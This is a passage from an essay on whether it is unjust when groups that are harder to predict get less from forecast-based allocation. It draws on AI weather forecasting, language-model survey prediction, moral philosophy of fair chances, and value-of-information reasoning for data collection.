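In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared African rainfall forecasts from three machine-learning models with those from the ECMWF's physics-based model. They first corrected all the forecasts statistically, as a national weather service would. The machine-learning models had a median advantage of about 5%. They did better in wet regions but worse in dry highlands, where the physics-based model's finer grid captures the effect of mountains on rainfall.

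Nath and colleagues scored every forecast against three separate rainfall datasets, because Africa has few rain gauges and the number is falling. A shortage of gauges makes rainfall harder to forecast and the accuracy of forecasts harder to check.

The gap in forecast quality between rich and poor countries can shrink. *Global MetNet* predicts rain up to 12 hours ahead from satellite data and does not depend on ground radar, which many poor countries lack. According to *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025), its forecasts for the Global South are about as good as those of the standard physics-based model in the Global North, and better in most of the conditions tested. This compares a new system in the South with an older one in the North. The gap between Global MetNet's own forecasts for the two regions closes for moderate rain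 but not in every condition.

### Language models as forecasters of people

Planners could also ask a language model how a group feels or how it would react to a policy, which is much cheaper than a survey. The study of life satisfaction described earlier found larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, found the same pattern with a different question. They used a survey that asked about 130,000 people in 125 countries what share of people in their country would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Four models then predicted the average answer in each country.

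The table gives the average error in percentage points. The models' input was only the country's name in the first column, and in the second it also included how many people there said they would contribute themselves.

| Model | Country name only | With people's own willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

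The best model was about as accurate as a regression fitted to the survey. Giving the models more information made two of them worse, because they relied on it too heavily. All four had larger errors in poorer and less connected countries, and national income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error. The information that helped the best models also came from a survey, so a planner in a poorly surveyed country would lack it. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may be more accurate.

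Predicting individuals is harder than predicting national averages. *SocioBench* (2025) tested whether language models could predict individual people's answers to international social surveys. The models were right 30% to 40% of the time, and were generally less accurate for respondents from Africa than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania. Women's answers were easier to predict than men's in the two subjects where the researchers compared them, so the group predicted less accurately was not always the one people might expect.

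A model can be good at predicting people's answers but bad at predicting how a policy would change them. Suppose 60% of people would apply for a job if a person reviewed their application and 50% would if an algorithm did. A model that predicts 90% and 80% is off by 30 points both times but gets the ten-point effect right. A model that predicts 55% for both is off by only five points each time but predicts no effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about social science experiments in general.

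In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers used language models to imitate particular people and ran the same experiments on the imitations and on the people. The imitations' answers about hiring by algorithm were inaccurate, but they correctly reproduced its effect on people's willingness to apply and their expectations of getting the job. In other experiments, the imitations got the effect wrong. The models also seemed to imitate older people better than younger ones, though this bias distorts estimates of a policy's effect only if it changes with the policy.

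Further training on real experiments can make language models' predictions more accurate and less biased. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. When the models had seen some conditions of an experiment, their predictions for its other conditions improved by 71%. A measure of bias between demographic groups fell by only 10.6%. All these studies measured forecast errors, and none used a language model to decide who should get help.

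### From forecast errors to people's lives

A forecast error lowers someone's welfare only if it changes a decision and the decision matters to that person. Few researchers have traced all of these steps. In a study described by Columbia SIPA (2026), Jeffrey Shrader, Stephan Thies and colleagues asked professional forecasters how much more accurate US temperature forecasts could become, then estimated that improvements on that scale could cut annual heat deaths by 18% by 2100. This is a projection for a rich country where most people can already get a forecast and many can act on it.

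Equally accurate forecasts might save fewer lives in places where warnings don't reach people effectively. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (2024) notes that forecasters correctly predicted many of the deadliest disasters of recent decades, but the warnings did not reach people in a useful form. About a third of the world, mostly in the poorest countries, has no effective early warning system. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) finds almost no rigorous evidence that AI-based warning systems improve health or other outcomes across a population. A planner who made forecasts equally accurate everywhere might therefore achieve little without also paying for sirens, text messages and shelters.

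Simulations and field trials each lack some of the information needed to judge welfare. Aiken and colleagues used household surveys as a substitute for full information, which allowed them to count the poor regions that a programme would miss. But they could not observe how much better off those regions would have been with aid. Surveys also measure possessions or income more easily than well-being, and they can contain errors.

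A trial can compare what happens to people when decision-makers have a forecast with what happens when they don't. Grimon and Mills could therefore estimate how much the score helped children on average, but they could not count the children in danger whom workers still failed to investigate, because nobody knew which children those were.

Small groups make trials difficult too. If 170 Black children are split evenly between the two halves of a trial, the difference in their average results has a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least 0.43 standard deviations, more than eight times the average that Grimon and Mills found. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 12,500 Black children. If their share of the trial matched their share of the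 Colorado sample, the trial would need around 345,000 children in total. In a place where half of the reported children were Black, about 25,000 would be enough.

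## Is it unjust to give less to people because they are harder to predict?

Some of the forecasts in the previous section predicted the wrong thing, and others were less accurate than they could have been. Few people would defend those faults. The moral question is harder when forecasts are calibrated and the optimiser makes the best possible use of them, so that a group gets less only because its members are harder to predict. Philosophers disagree about whether this is unjust, and much of the disagreement is about whether anything matters besides total welfare.

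In the earlier treatment example, a clinic has 100 places for 900 majority members and 100 minority members. Both groups have as much to gain, but the clinic measures the minority less reliably, so ranking patients by shrunk forecasts gives the minority 0.7 places on average instead of ten. Suppose Carla, from the majority, and Dev, from the minority, would each gain 17 points, enough to put both among the 100 who would gain most. If the measurement errors are random, Carla has a 78% chance of getting a place and Dev has 3%.

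### The case for maximising expected welfare

John Harsanyi made his case for adding up welfare in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, call their main results the Impartial Observer Theorem and the Social Aggregation Theorem. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the premises of the aggregation theorem roughly as follows:

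1. Each individual follows expected utility theory, which means ranking risky options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible outcomes.
2. Social welfare depends only on individuals' expected utilities, and rises when they rise.
3. Society's choices also follow expected utility theory.

The premises imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between two policies. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between their utilities under the two policies, and by the third premise social welfare is halfway too. So social welfare must be a function of individual utilities that always turns halfway points into halfway points. The only increasing functions that do this are weighted sums, possibly plus a constant. Giving everyone the same weight requires a further assumption of impartiality.

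A planner who rejects maximising total welfare may choose something that everybody expects to be worse for them. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about how a benevolent AI should combine people's preferences, makes this argument. Suppose a planner can either give two people 4 points each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 10 points and which gets nothing. Each person can expect 5 points on average from the coin toss, but a planner who dislikes unequal outcomes might still choose the certain 4.

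The Impartial Observer Theorem leads to a similar conclusion. Its observer is equally likely to turn out to be any member of society. In the clinic, ranking by shrunk forecasts gives this observer an expected gain of 1.61 points, slightly more than any other use of the same measurements. An observer who cared only about expected welfare would therefore choose this rule, even though it usually passes Dev over and the observer has a one in ten chance of belonging to Dev's group.

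On this view, the clinic gives Dev's welfare the same weight as anyone else's. Dev's loss is regrettable, because a better-informed clinic would have treated him, but the clinic did not wrong him by acting on its evidence. If it chose more minority members using the same measurements, it would take places from people who would gain more on average.

Critics object to the theorem on two grounds. One is that its utilities may not measure well-being at all. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses this objection, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". Expected utility theory derives the utilities from people's choices between risky options, so their sum might not be a total of how well people's lives go.

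The economist Peter Diamond attacked the third premise in 1967. Suppose that giving the only place to Carla would be as good as giving it to Dev. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving the place to Carla. Diamond thought that this conflicts with what people believe about fairness, since the coin gives both a chance.

*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) defends judging policies by their final outcomes against Diamond's criticism, and examines how this approach could allow for fair chances. One way to save the theorem is to treat "Carla won a fair draw" and "the clinic picked Carla" as different outcomes. But the optimiser must then put a value on fair treatment, which a sum of forecast health gains leaves out. Diamond's example also involves options of equal value, whereas the clinic's evidence favours Carla. His example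 supports giving weight to people's chances but leaves open how much welfare a planner should give up for them.

### Do equally needy patients have equal claims?

Broome (1984) argued in *Selecting people randomly* that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness calls for random selection. His own theory starts from claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because one owes it to that person, not merely because it would do good overall. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

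Piller stresses that Broome thinks claims create two separate duties, to satisfy them and to satisfy them proportionally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste the kidney. A lottery would be less fair than that but fairer than choosing one patient directly, because an equal chance of getting the kidney partly makes up for only one patient getting it. Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway.

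Whether the clinic treats Dev unfairly therefore depends on whether he and Carla have equal claims. If the strength of a claim depends on how much treatment would actually help, their claims are equal but their chances are very different. If it depends on the clinic's evidence, Dev's claim is usually weaker, since the average shrunk forecast is 15.6 for patients like Carla and 11.4 for patients like Dev. Broome's theory does not settle which view is right, but if claims depended only on evidence, a hospital could weaken a patient's claim by deciding not to examine them. That is a good reason to base claims on how much treatment would actually help.

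People may also have claims to something other than the treatment. In Piller's example, young patients have stronger claims than old ones if everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, but not if everyone simply has a claim to medical attention. Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest that an accurate prediction could be one of the goods that fairness covers. If so, Dev gets less of this good than Carla however the clinic allocates its places.

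### Would a lottery help?

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply Broome's theory to forecasts. They argue that people with stronger claims should get better chances, but that people with weaker claims should still get some chance. Always choosing the people with the highest forecasts violates this, because it gives no chance to anyone below the cutoff. They also argue that this practice treats uncertain forecasts as more reliable than they are.

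The table shows what several rules would achieve in the clinic, on average.

| Rule for filling 100 places | Places for the minority | Carla's chance | Dev's chance | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest shrunk forecasts | 0.7 | 78% | 3% | 1,610 |
| Highest estimates, with equal selection rates | 10 | 74% | 29% | 1,596 |
| Highest raw estimates | 24.5 | 66% | 54% | 1,552 |
| Lottery weighted by the probability of being among the 100 who would gain most | 10 | 58% | 17% | 1,519 |
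| Highest estimates, after making the majority's equally noisy | 10 | 29% | 29% | 1,314 |
| Equal chances for everyone | 10 | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

The weighted lottery gives the minority as many places as full information would, because its members' probabilities add up to ten. But reserving ten places for the minority and giving them to the members with the highest estimates does more for both Dev and Carla, and produces a higher total. Even an unreliable measurement is better than chance at finding patients who would gain a lot. The lottery's advantage is that patients with low estimates still have some chance of a place.

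Raw ranking comes closer to giving Carla and Dev equal chances, but it gives other people very unequal chances. A minority member who would gain 10 points has a 22% chance of a place, while a majority member who would gain the same has about a 0.1% chance. The clinic could equalise chances at every level of gain by adding artificial errors to the majority's estimates. Compared with equal selection rates, this would leave Carla much worse off and Dev no better off.

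A lottery can also be unfair to people with very strong claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that someone who would lose only a finger should not be able to win a medicine that someone else needs to survive. In response, Jain and colleagues propose giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff. In one version, half of the places go to the people with the strongest claims, and the other half are allocated by a lottery whose number of entrants equals the total number of places. In the clinic, this would raise the minority's average from 0.7 places to only about 1.3, because most of its members have shrunk forecasts far below the cutoff.

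Jain and colleagues tested their methods on Swiss unemployment records for 78,294 people who had not received assistance. They imagined a programme to help the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. About 63% of those the models ranked highest stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44% overall. Drawing lots for half of the places near the cutoff lowered the 63% figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

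Another of their methods retrains the model 11 times on random samples of the data. Everyone whom all 11 versions rank in the top quarter gets a place. A lottery fills the remaining places, and each person's weight in it depends on how many versions ranked them in the top quarter. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and lowered the share of correct choices from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising the same number of places near the cutoff instead lowered it to 63.7%.

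Jain and colleagues' third method concerns people who are unlike most others in the data. These outliers made up about 20% of the population but got only 1% to 3% of the places when the programme chose the people with the highest forecasts. That could be because the models had little data on people like them, or because fewer of them were at high risk. Jain and colleagues would draw lots among all the outliers for the places that a few of them would have won. The group would get no more places than before, so each outlier would have about a 1% to 4% chance of a place, compared with 25% for the population as a whole.

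### When a chance is only the planner's ignorance

Dev's 3% may not be a real chance. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that we should be able to tell the loser of a fair lottery, truthfully, that they could easily have won. A coin toss meets this condition because a slightly different throw would have reversed the result. Spiekermann contrasts it with giving a good to whichever of two 50-year-olds drew the lower number in a lottery for university places decades earlier. Even if nobody knows the result in advance, the loser could have won only with a different number, which would probably have meant a different university and a different life.

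If the clinic's errors come from a blood test that varies from day to day, Dev could easily have had a higher reading. If they come from decades of missing records, his result was settled long ago, and he can complain, as Broome puts it, that winning was "never on the cards". In that case the 3% is the share of patients like Dev who get places, and Dev's own chance is 0% or 100%. Castro and Loi make this point against researchers who treat a group's error rate as each member's chance of an error.

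Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, suggests asking instead whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. Suppose a patient has a raw estimate of 20. If they belong to the majority, their shrunk forecast is 18 and they get a place at the clinic. If they belong to the minority, it is 12 and they do not, so the decision depends on group membership. Castro allows this where membership is relevant to the strength of someone's claim, so applying the test still requires deciding whether claims depend on facts or on evidence.

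Castro also prefers systems whose mistakes could easily have gone the other way. Suppose that admitting students by exam results is as accurate as admitting them by their parents' education. A student who has a bad day in the exam could easily have done better, but a student rejected because of their parents' education could not. Missing medical records resemble parental education in this respect, and taking a fresh measurement would make Dev's exclusion less inevitable even if it did not improve accuracy.

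### What Dev could object to

According to contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, the morality of an action depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections do not add up to outweigh a large one. They disagree about whether these objections should depend on people's prospects before an action (ex ante) or on how those people actually fare (ex post). *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) is a leading defence of the ex ante version.

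Before anyone visits the clinic, the minority has a stronger objection to ranking by shrunk forecasts than the majority has to equal selection rates. Ranking by shrunk forecasts gives each majority member an expected gain of 1.78 points and each minority member 0.11 points. Equal selection rates would change these figures to 1.63 and 1.31. Each minority member therefore expects to lose 1.2 points under shrunk ranking, while each majority member expects to lose only 0.15 points under equal rates. Shrunk ranking still produces the larger total gain, because the majority has 900 members and the minority has 100.

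The result changes once the clinic has its measurements. The majority members who would lose places under equal selection rates have forecast gains of about 14.5 points, while the minority members who would replace them have forecast gains between 12.3 and 14.4. Each displaced majority member now has a stronger objection than their replacement, even though nobody's true gain has changed. This illustrates Suikkanen's criticism, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, that ex ante views give moral importance to irrelevant information about who people are.

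After the fact, Dev can object that he went without 17 points of benefit, and the forecast doesn't make up for that. But some patients will miss a benefit that large under any rule the clinic could adopt. Carla also misses it 22% of the time under shrunk ranking, so comparing only the largest individual losses does little to distinguish the rules. Ex post views also have trouble with ordinary social risks, such as a vaccine that protects millions from a mild illness but kills one person. Suikkanen proposes considering both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

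*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for reducing a complaint's strength according to objective risk, not risk that exists only relative to someone's evidence. Dev's complaint would then keep its full strength, because the treatment would certainly give him 17 points and his average forecast of 11.4 reflects what the clinic does not know about him. The clinic still could not tell him apart from a patient with the same reading who would gain very little. But it could know that about ten minority members have complaints like his, which is a reason to change the rule for the group or measure its members better.

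### When is it wrong to judge people by their group?

The clinic trusts Dev's reading less because readings for people in his group are often wrong. This is statistical discrimination, which means using evidence about a group to decide how to treat its members. Every forecast relies on what happened to other people, so forbidding all such evidence would rule out forecasting.

*People are not coins* (2022) discusses a test from Castro's earlier work, under which a decision fails to respect people as individuals if it exposes them to a risk of misclassification that they could reasonably reject. The paper suggests that a decision can still be fair if they could not reasonably reject the risk. Dev's 97% risk of being missed seems easy to reject if a second reading would cost little, but it is harder to reject if the only way to reduce it is to turn away patients with higher forecasts.

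The risk also matters more if someone faces it at one institution after another. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who turns away left-handed applicants. People might regard this as merely irrational, but they would think differently if left-handed people lost opportunities everywhere. If ten clinics measured Dev independently and each gave him a 3% chance, he would have roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one place. If they all relied on the same poor record, applying to more clinics would not help him. Shared systems are common in hiring. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor.

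Much of the debate about unequal accuracy began with COMPAS, software that predicts whether US defendants will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White defendants. The company that made it replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at similar rates. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since shown that a system usually cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

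*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group. That helps a decision maker know what to believe about someone, but not how to treat them. The clinic's shrunk forecasts are calibrated for both groups, yet the clinic misses 22% of patients like Carla and 97% of patients like Dev. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that calibration is not always necessary for fairness. It describes a judge whose scores are miscalibrated between men and women but have equal error rates, so the average expected harm is the same for both.

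However, unequal error rates are not always unjust. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people in different rooms, each carrying a coin with a known bias. A forecaster who knows every coin's exact bias could not do better, but the error rates may still differ between rooms. Pfohl and colleagues showed that the same can happen in medicine when groups differ in their health. But this cannot justify the gap between Carla and Dev, because true gains have the same distribution in both groups, and the whole gap comes from how well the clinic measures those gains.

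### Is being measured badly a separate wrong?

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a forecast can be unjust regardless of any decision based on it. On their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. They argue that sensors, censuses and medical research tend to work better for people who are already better off, and that this helps sustain other inequalities.

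The word "disproportionately" limits what the principle demands. It could require the clinic to accept slightly worse measurements of the majority to measure the minority much better, but it does not require the clinic to spoil the majority's measurements just to make the two groups equal. The principle also applies only to systematically disadvantaged groups. If Dev's group were rich and had poor records because its members rarely needed a doctor, Lazar and Stone would have less reason to object, though Dev might have the same claim to treatment.

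One difficulty is that bad measurement sometimes benefits a group, as it did the minority when the optimiser relied on raw estimates. Anyone who thinks the minority was still wronged in that case must explain the wrong by something other than lost welfare, such as a lack of respect. Zhang (2022) argues more generally in *Affirmative Algorithms* that equal accuracy is hard to measure and would not ensure equal justice.

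People who know these systems do not all want equal accuracy. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), one participant thought that if accuracy could not be equal, it should be higher for larger groups, but also wanted priority for the groups suffering the most abuse. A social worker preferred to know where the predictions were less accurate, so that staff could find out why. Another participant, asked whether different error rates were unfair, said it depended on the reason for the difference.

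### Ignorance that someone could have avoided

Lazar and Stone treat the reason for a difference in accuracy as central. They consider poor accuracy a more serious injustice if the people responsible could have avoided it, if it results from past injustice, or if a powerful organisation such as a government relies on the model. They cite exam-monitoring software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. They see no injustice in the different error rates in Hedden's example, because nobody there is disadvantaged and nothing is at stake.

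For someone who cares only about expected welfare, the history makes no direct difference. A missing record reduces Dev's well-being by the same amount whether an earlier clinic refused to see his parents or a flood destroyed the archive. On this view, avoidable ignorance is a mistake if getting the information would have increased expected welfare on balance. Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, recommends acquiring more data to widen access to opportunity, and explains why leaving demographic variables out of the data does not correct the unequal errors.

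Others think a decision maker can do wrong by compounding an earlier injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, examines this concern for algorithms that predict bad outcomes more often for disadvantaged groups, which can happen even when the predictions are equally accurate across groups. Poor measurement can also compound an injustice. If hospitals once turned Dev's family away, his record is thin, so the clinic trusts his reading less. It then turns him away too, and his record is still thin at the next decision.

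Past injustice may not explain everything that seems wrong with a forecast. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and burden demographic groups unevenly in an unjust society. It argues that existing theories, including those based on compounding injustice and predictive justice, cannot fully explain why the two seem morally different.

A history of exclusion also doesn't settle who should bear the burden of the remedy. If the clinic gives Dev's group more places without improving its measurements, majority patients with higher forecast gains lose places, though they may have had no part in the earlier wrong. Paying for better measurements can spread the burden more widely, for example among taxpayers. A clinic that could afford those measurements and chose not to take them cannot defend itself by saying it acted on the best evidence it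 had.

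## Can better data solve the problem, and would a maximiser pay for it?

Better data can remove some forecast errors, though adding more records of the wrong kind does not. But data cost money that could pay for help, so an optimiser buys them only if it expects the better decisions to be worth more than the cost. They often aren't worth it for a small group, because a study can cost about as much as it would for a large group but benefit fewer people.

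### What information is worth

The value of information is the welfare an optimiser can expect if it learns something before acting, minus the welfare it can expect if it acts now. Suppose a new treatment will either raise or lower the welfare of everyone in a group by six points, with equal probability. If the optimiser decides now, its expected gain is zero whether or not it treats the group. If it can find out first, it gains six points per person half the time and nothing otherwise, so the information is worth three points per person.

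Suppose that finding out takes a study costing 1,000 points, the welfare the same money would have produced elsewhere. For a group of 900 people, the information is worth 2,700 points and the optimiser pays for the study. For a group of 100 it is worth only 300, so the optimiser declines. The rule is to run the study if

number of people affected × value per person > cost of the study,

which here requires at least 334 people. The optimiser gives every member of the small group full weight and makes no mistake by its own standard. The group stays poorly predicted because learning about it would lower the total.

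The study can still be worthwhile for the small group if its members have more at stake. If the treatment could raise or lower their welfare by 24 points, the information would be worth 12 points per member, or 1,200 in total. Ten groups of 100 could justify a joint survey costing 1,500 points, though none of them could justify its own. A study of one small group would also be worthwhile if it improved four separate decisions by 300 points each.

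Information is worth nothing to an optimiser if it cannot change a decision. If a treatment is free and would raise everyone's welfare by either 4 or 16 points, the optimiser would go ahead in both cases, so it has no reason to pay for a study to find out which figure is right.

This creates a further difficulty for groups whose measurements are very noisy. In the earlier example of a treatment that subtracts 15 points, perfect measurement would be worth 0.20 points per minority member and 0.07 per majority member, because the majority's readings are already fairly good. The majority's total would still be higher, at 63 points against 20, because the group is so much larger. But one extra ordinary reading would be worth only 0.011 points per minority member, compared with 0.031 per majority member, because minority readings are so noisy that a second one rarely changes who gets treated.

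A third reading would add about 0.016 points per minority member, more than the second would. If obtaining each reading used up 0.013 points, one extra reading per minority member would lower total welfare, but three would raise it. An optimiser that evaluates only one small improvement at a time could therefore miss a larger one that is worth making.

### How large a study is worthwhile?

Medical researchers have applied this reasoning to rare diseases. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018) considered two ways of treating haemophilia A, an inherited bleeding disorder: regular preventive treatment tailored to the patient, and treatment only when needed. They assumed that a trial would cost $1 million plus $5,000 per participant, and that 200 new patients a year would need treatment over the next 20 years.

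The best trial for these 4,000 patients had 46 participants and an expected net benefit of $141 million, compared with 268 participants and $109 million for a conventional trial. It also required much weaker evidence, with a 36% chance of approving a preventive treatment that was no more effective than the alternative, while regulators usually allow 2.5%.

With fewer than about 3,000 patients, the best decision was to adopt the preventive treatment on existing evidence, without a trial. That would be the case here if the results stayed useful for ten years instead of 20. The minimum population for a worthwhile trial depended heavily on how close the treatment's expected benefit was to its extra cost. It fell to 200 when the two were equal, and rose to 390,000 when the treatment cost nothing extra, because a trial was then very unlikely to change the decision. More uncertainty about the treatment's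 benefit also lowered the minimum.

A group that is too small for a trial may be harmed by an untested treatment or miss out on one that would have worked. When Pearce and colleagues raised the cost of the preventive treatment above its expected benefit, the best decision for populations under 640 was to keep the old treatment, again without a trial.

Even a study with no fixed cost should be smaller for a smaller population. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, show that the best number of participants grows roughly with the square root of the population. In one example, the existing treatment works for half of patients, and the new treatment's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If n of the N patients try the new treatment in a trial, their formula implies that the expected number of successes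 lost, compared with knowing the better treatment from the start, is about

n/8 + N/(8n).

The n/8 term is the loss to participants, who get the new treatment even if it is worse. The N/(8n) term is the loss to later patients if the trial points to the wrong treatment. The sum is smallest when n is the square root of N, which gives ten participants for a population of 100 (the exact answer is nine) and 100 for a population of 10,000. The larger trial's estimate would be about three times as precise.

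*A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* reaches a similar conclusion with a method that adds participants as long as the information they provide is worth more than the cost of including them. *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* reports that late-stage trials are significantly smaller for the rarest diseases than for less rare ones. Recruiting is also harder when few people have a disease, so the smaller trials don't show that planners weighed costs and benefits this way.

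### Dividing a data budget

A planner that surveys several groups has to decide how many people to ask in each. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, comes from a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It sets

group's sample = total sample × (W × σ) / (sum of W × σ over all groups),

where W is the group's share of the population and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures within that group. This makes the estimate of the population average as precise as possible if every interview costs the same.

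Suppose a city has 900,000 majority members and 100,000 minority members, and its government can afford 360 interviews. Well-being has a standard deviation of 4 in the majority and 12 in the minority. Population share times standard deviation (W × σ) is then 3.6 for the majority and 1.2 for the minority, so the minority gets a quarter of the interviews.

| Rule | Majority interviews | Minority interviews | Standard error, majority average | Standard error, minority average | Standard error, city average |
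|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 324 | 36 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| Neyman allocation | 270 | 90 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Equal samples | 180 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

The minority gets extra interviews here only because its members vary more. If both groups had the same standard deviation, Neyman allocation would give it 36 interviews, in proportion to its share of the population. To use the rule, the planner also needs a rough estimate of each group's standard deviation, which it may not have for a group it has hardly surveyed.

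Neyman allocation suits a planner who needs the city average, but one who will make a separate decision for each group should give the minority more interviews than Neyman allocation does. If the two decisions are about equally close, the best sample size for each group is roughly proportional to σ times the square root of the group's population, for the same reason as in the trial example. In this city, that gives each group 180 interviews.

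Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a planner who must use one model for two groups, as US lending law is often understood to require. The planner minimises a weighted average of the groups' errors. If the planner already knows how personal characteristics such as income and age vary within each group, the best sampling rule resembles Neyman allocation, with the planner's weights replacing population shares. If the groups are otherwise similar, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 mean sampling nine times as many people from the first group as from the second, and equal weights mean sampling the same number from each.

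If the planner also has to learn how characteristics vary, samples should be more equal. The best shared model is a compromise between the models that would suit each group alone, and the right compromise depends on how characteristics vary in both groups. A mistake about either group puts the compromise in the wrong place, and this costs more when the groups need very different models. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a simplified version of the bound that Fallah and colleagues derive for the expected loss is proportional to

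(0.81 + D) / (majority sample) + (0.01 + D) / (minority sample),

where D grows with the square of the difference between the groups' ideal models. The best ratio of samples is nine to one if D is 0, about 2.9 to one if D is 0.1, and about 1.3 to one if D is 1. This result comes from limits on the worst-case loss, so the best ratio in a particular case may differ.

Small mistakes in a shared model can also change the error for each group much more than the average error. In the earlier example, the true value is 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and the best single forecast is 0.1. If a limited sample produces a forecast of 0.09, the average squared error rises by only 0.0001, but the minority's rises by 0.018. A forecast of 0.11 would raise the average by the same amount and lower the minority's error by 0.018. A planner who monitors only the average would hardly notice either change.

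### Which extra data improve a model?

In machine learning, Rolf and colleagues argued in 2021 that choosing the training data should be part of designing a model. They found that the best mix of groups varied between tasks and was not necessarily equal. Researchers could in principle use their formula for a group's error to estimate how much the group would gain from more of its own data. But fitting the formula requires training many models, and Alloula and colleagues found in 2025 that small changes in the data could substantially alter the fitted curves.

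Their experiments also tested other common reasons, besides rarity, for collecting more data on a group: the model predicted it poorly, or nearly all its members had the same outcome. Like rarity, these were unreliable guides to whether more data would help. For example, patients with medical support devices were relatively rare in a set of chest X-rays, making up less than 20% of the original data, but adding more of them in further training did not reduce the model's errors for them.

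Alloula and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case that explains why the model's internal representations are a better guide. If the model represents people with the same outcome in nearly the same way regardless of group, changing the mix of further training data can have little effect on either group's accuracy. A developer can check for this similarity before paying for new data.

Similar choices arise when companies train language models on people's preferences. Human answers are expensive, so developers may use an AI model to guess most of them and pay people for the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that buying the answers that most improve average accuracy can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met every group's. For instance, if each answer from another group corrects a slightly larger error, the whole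 budget can go to that group.

Ding and colleagues tested other ways of spending the budget on simulated people, buying human answers for 20% of the questions. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of people raised the accuracy of that group's training data by nine to ten percentage points, but it used more than a third of the budget and lowered accuracy for the worst-represented people. The choice of weights had little effect on the final model. In the two datasets where they compared weights, the choice changed each measure of accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas choosing more informative questions raised accuracy by at least 0.37 points over two simpler methods.

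### Better prediction or more help?

A planner may do more good by helping everyone in a poor area than by paying to find the people in greatest need. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compare these approaches in a model where help raises a person's welfare by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, so people already near the maximum gain less. The planner must pay to predict each person's welfare but knows the average welfare in each area for free.

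In their simplest case, the share of well-off people varies evenly from area to area. Helping everyone in the worst-off areas does at least as well as targeting individuals if

price of prediction / budget ≥ h × (1 − g × (1 − b)).

Here h is the average share of well-off people, g measures how much areas differ, and b is the budget divided by the cost of helping everyone. Suppose h is 0.5, the share ranges from 10% to 90% across areas (so g is 0.8), and the budget covers a tenth of the population. Helping whole areas is then at least as good as using even perfect predictions if prediction would take 14% or more of the budget. The threshold rises to 41% if the share ranges only from 40% to 60%, and to 30% if the range stays at 10% to 90% but the budget covers half the population.

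If a poorly predicted minority is concentrated in poor areas, its members get help without anyone having to predict their individual needs. But the planner misses members who are scattered across richer areas, however poor they are.

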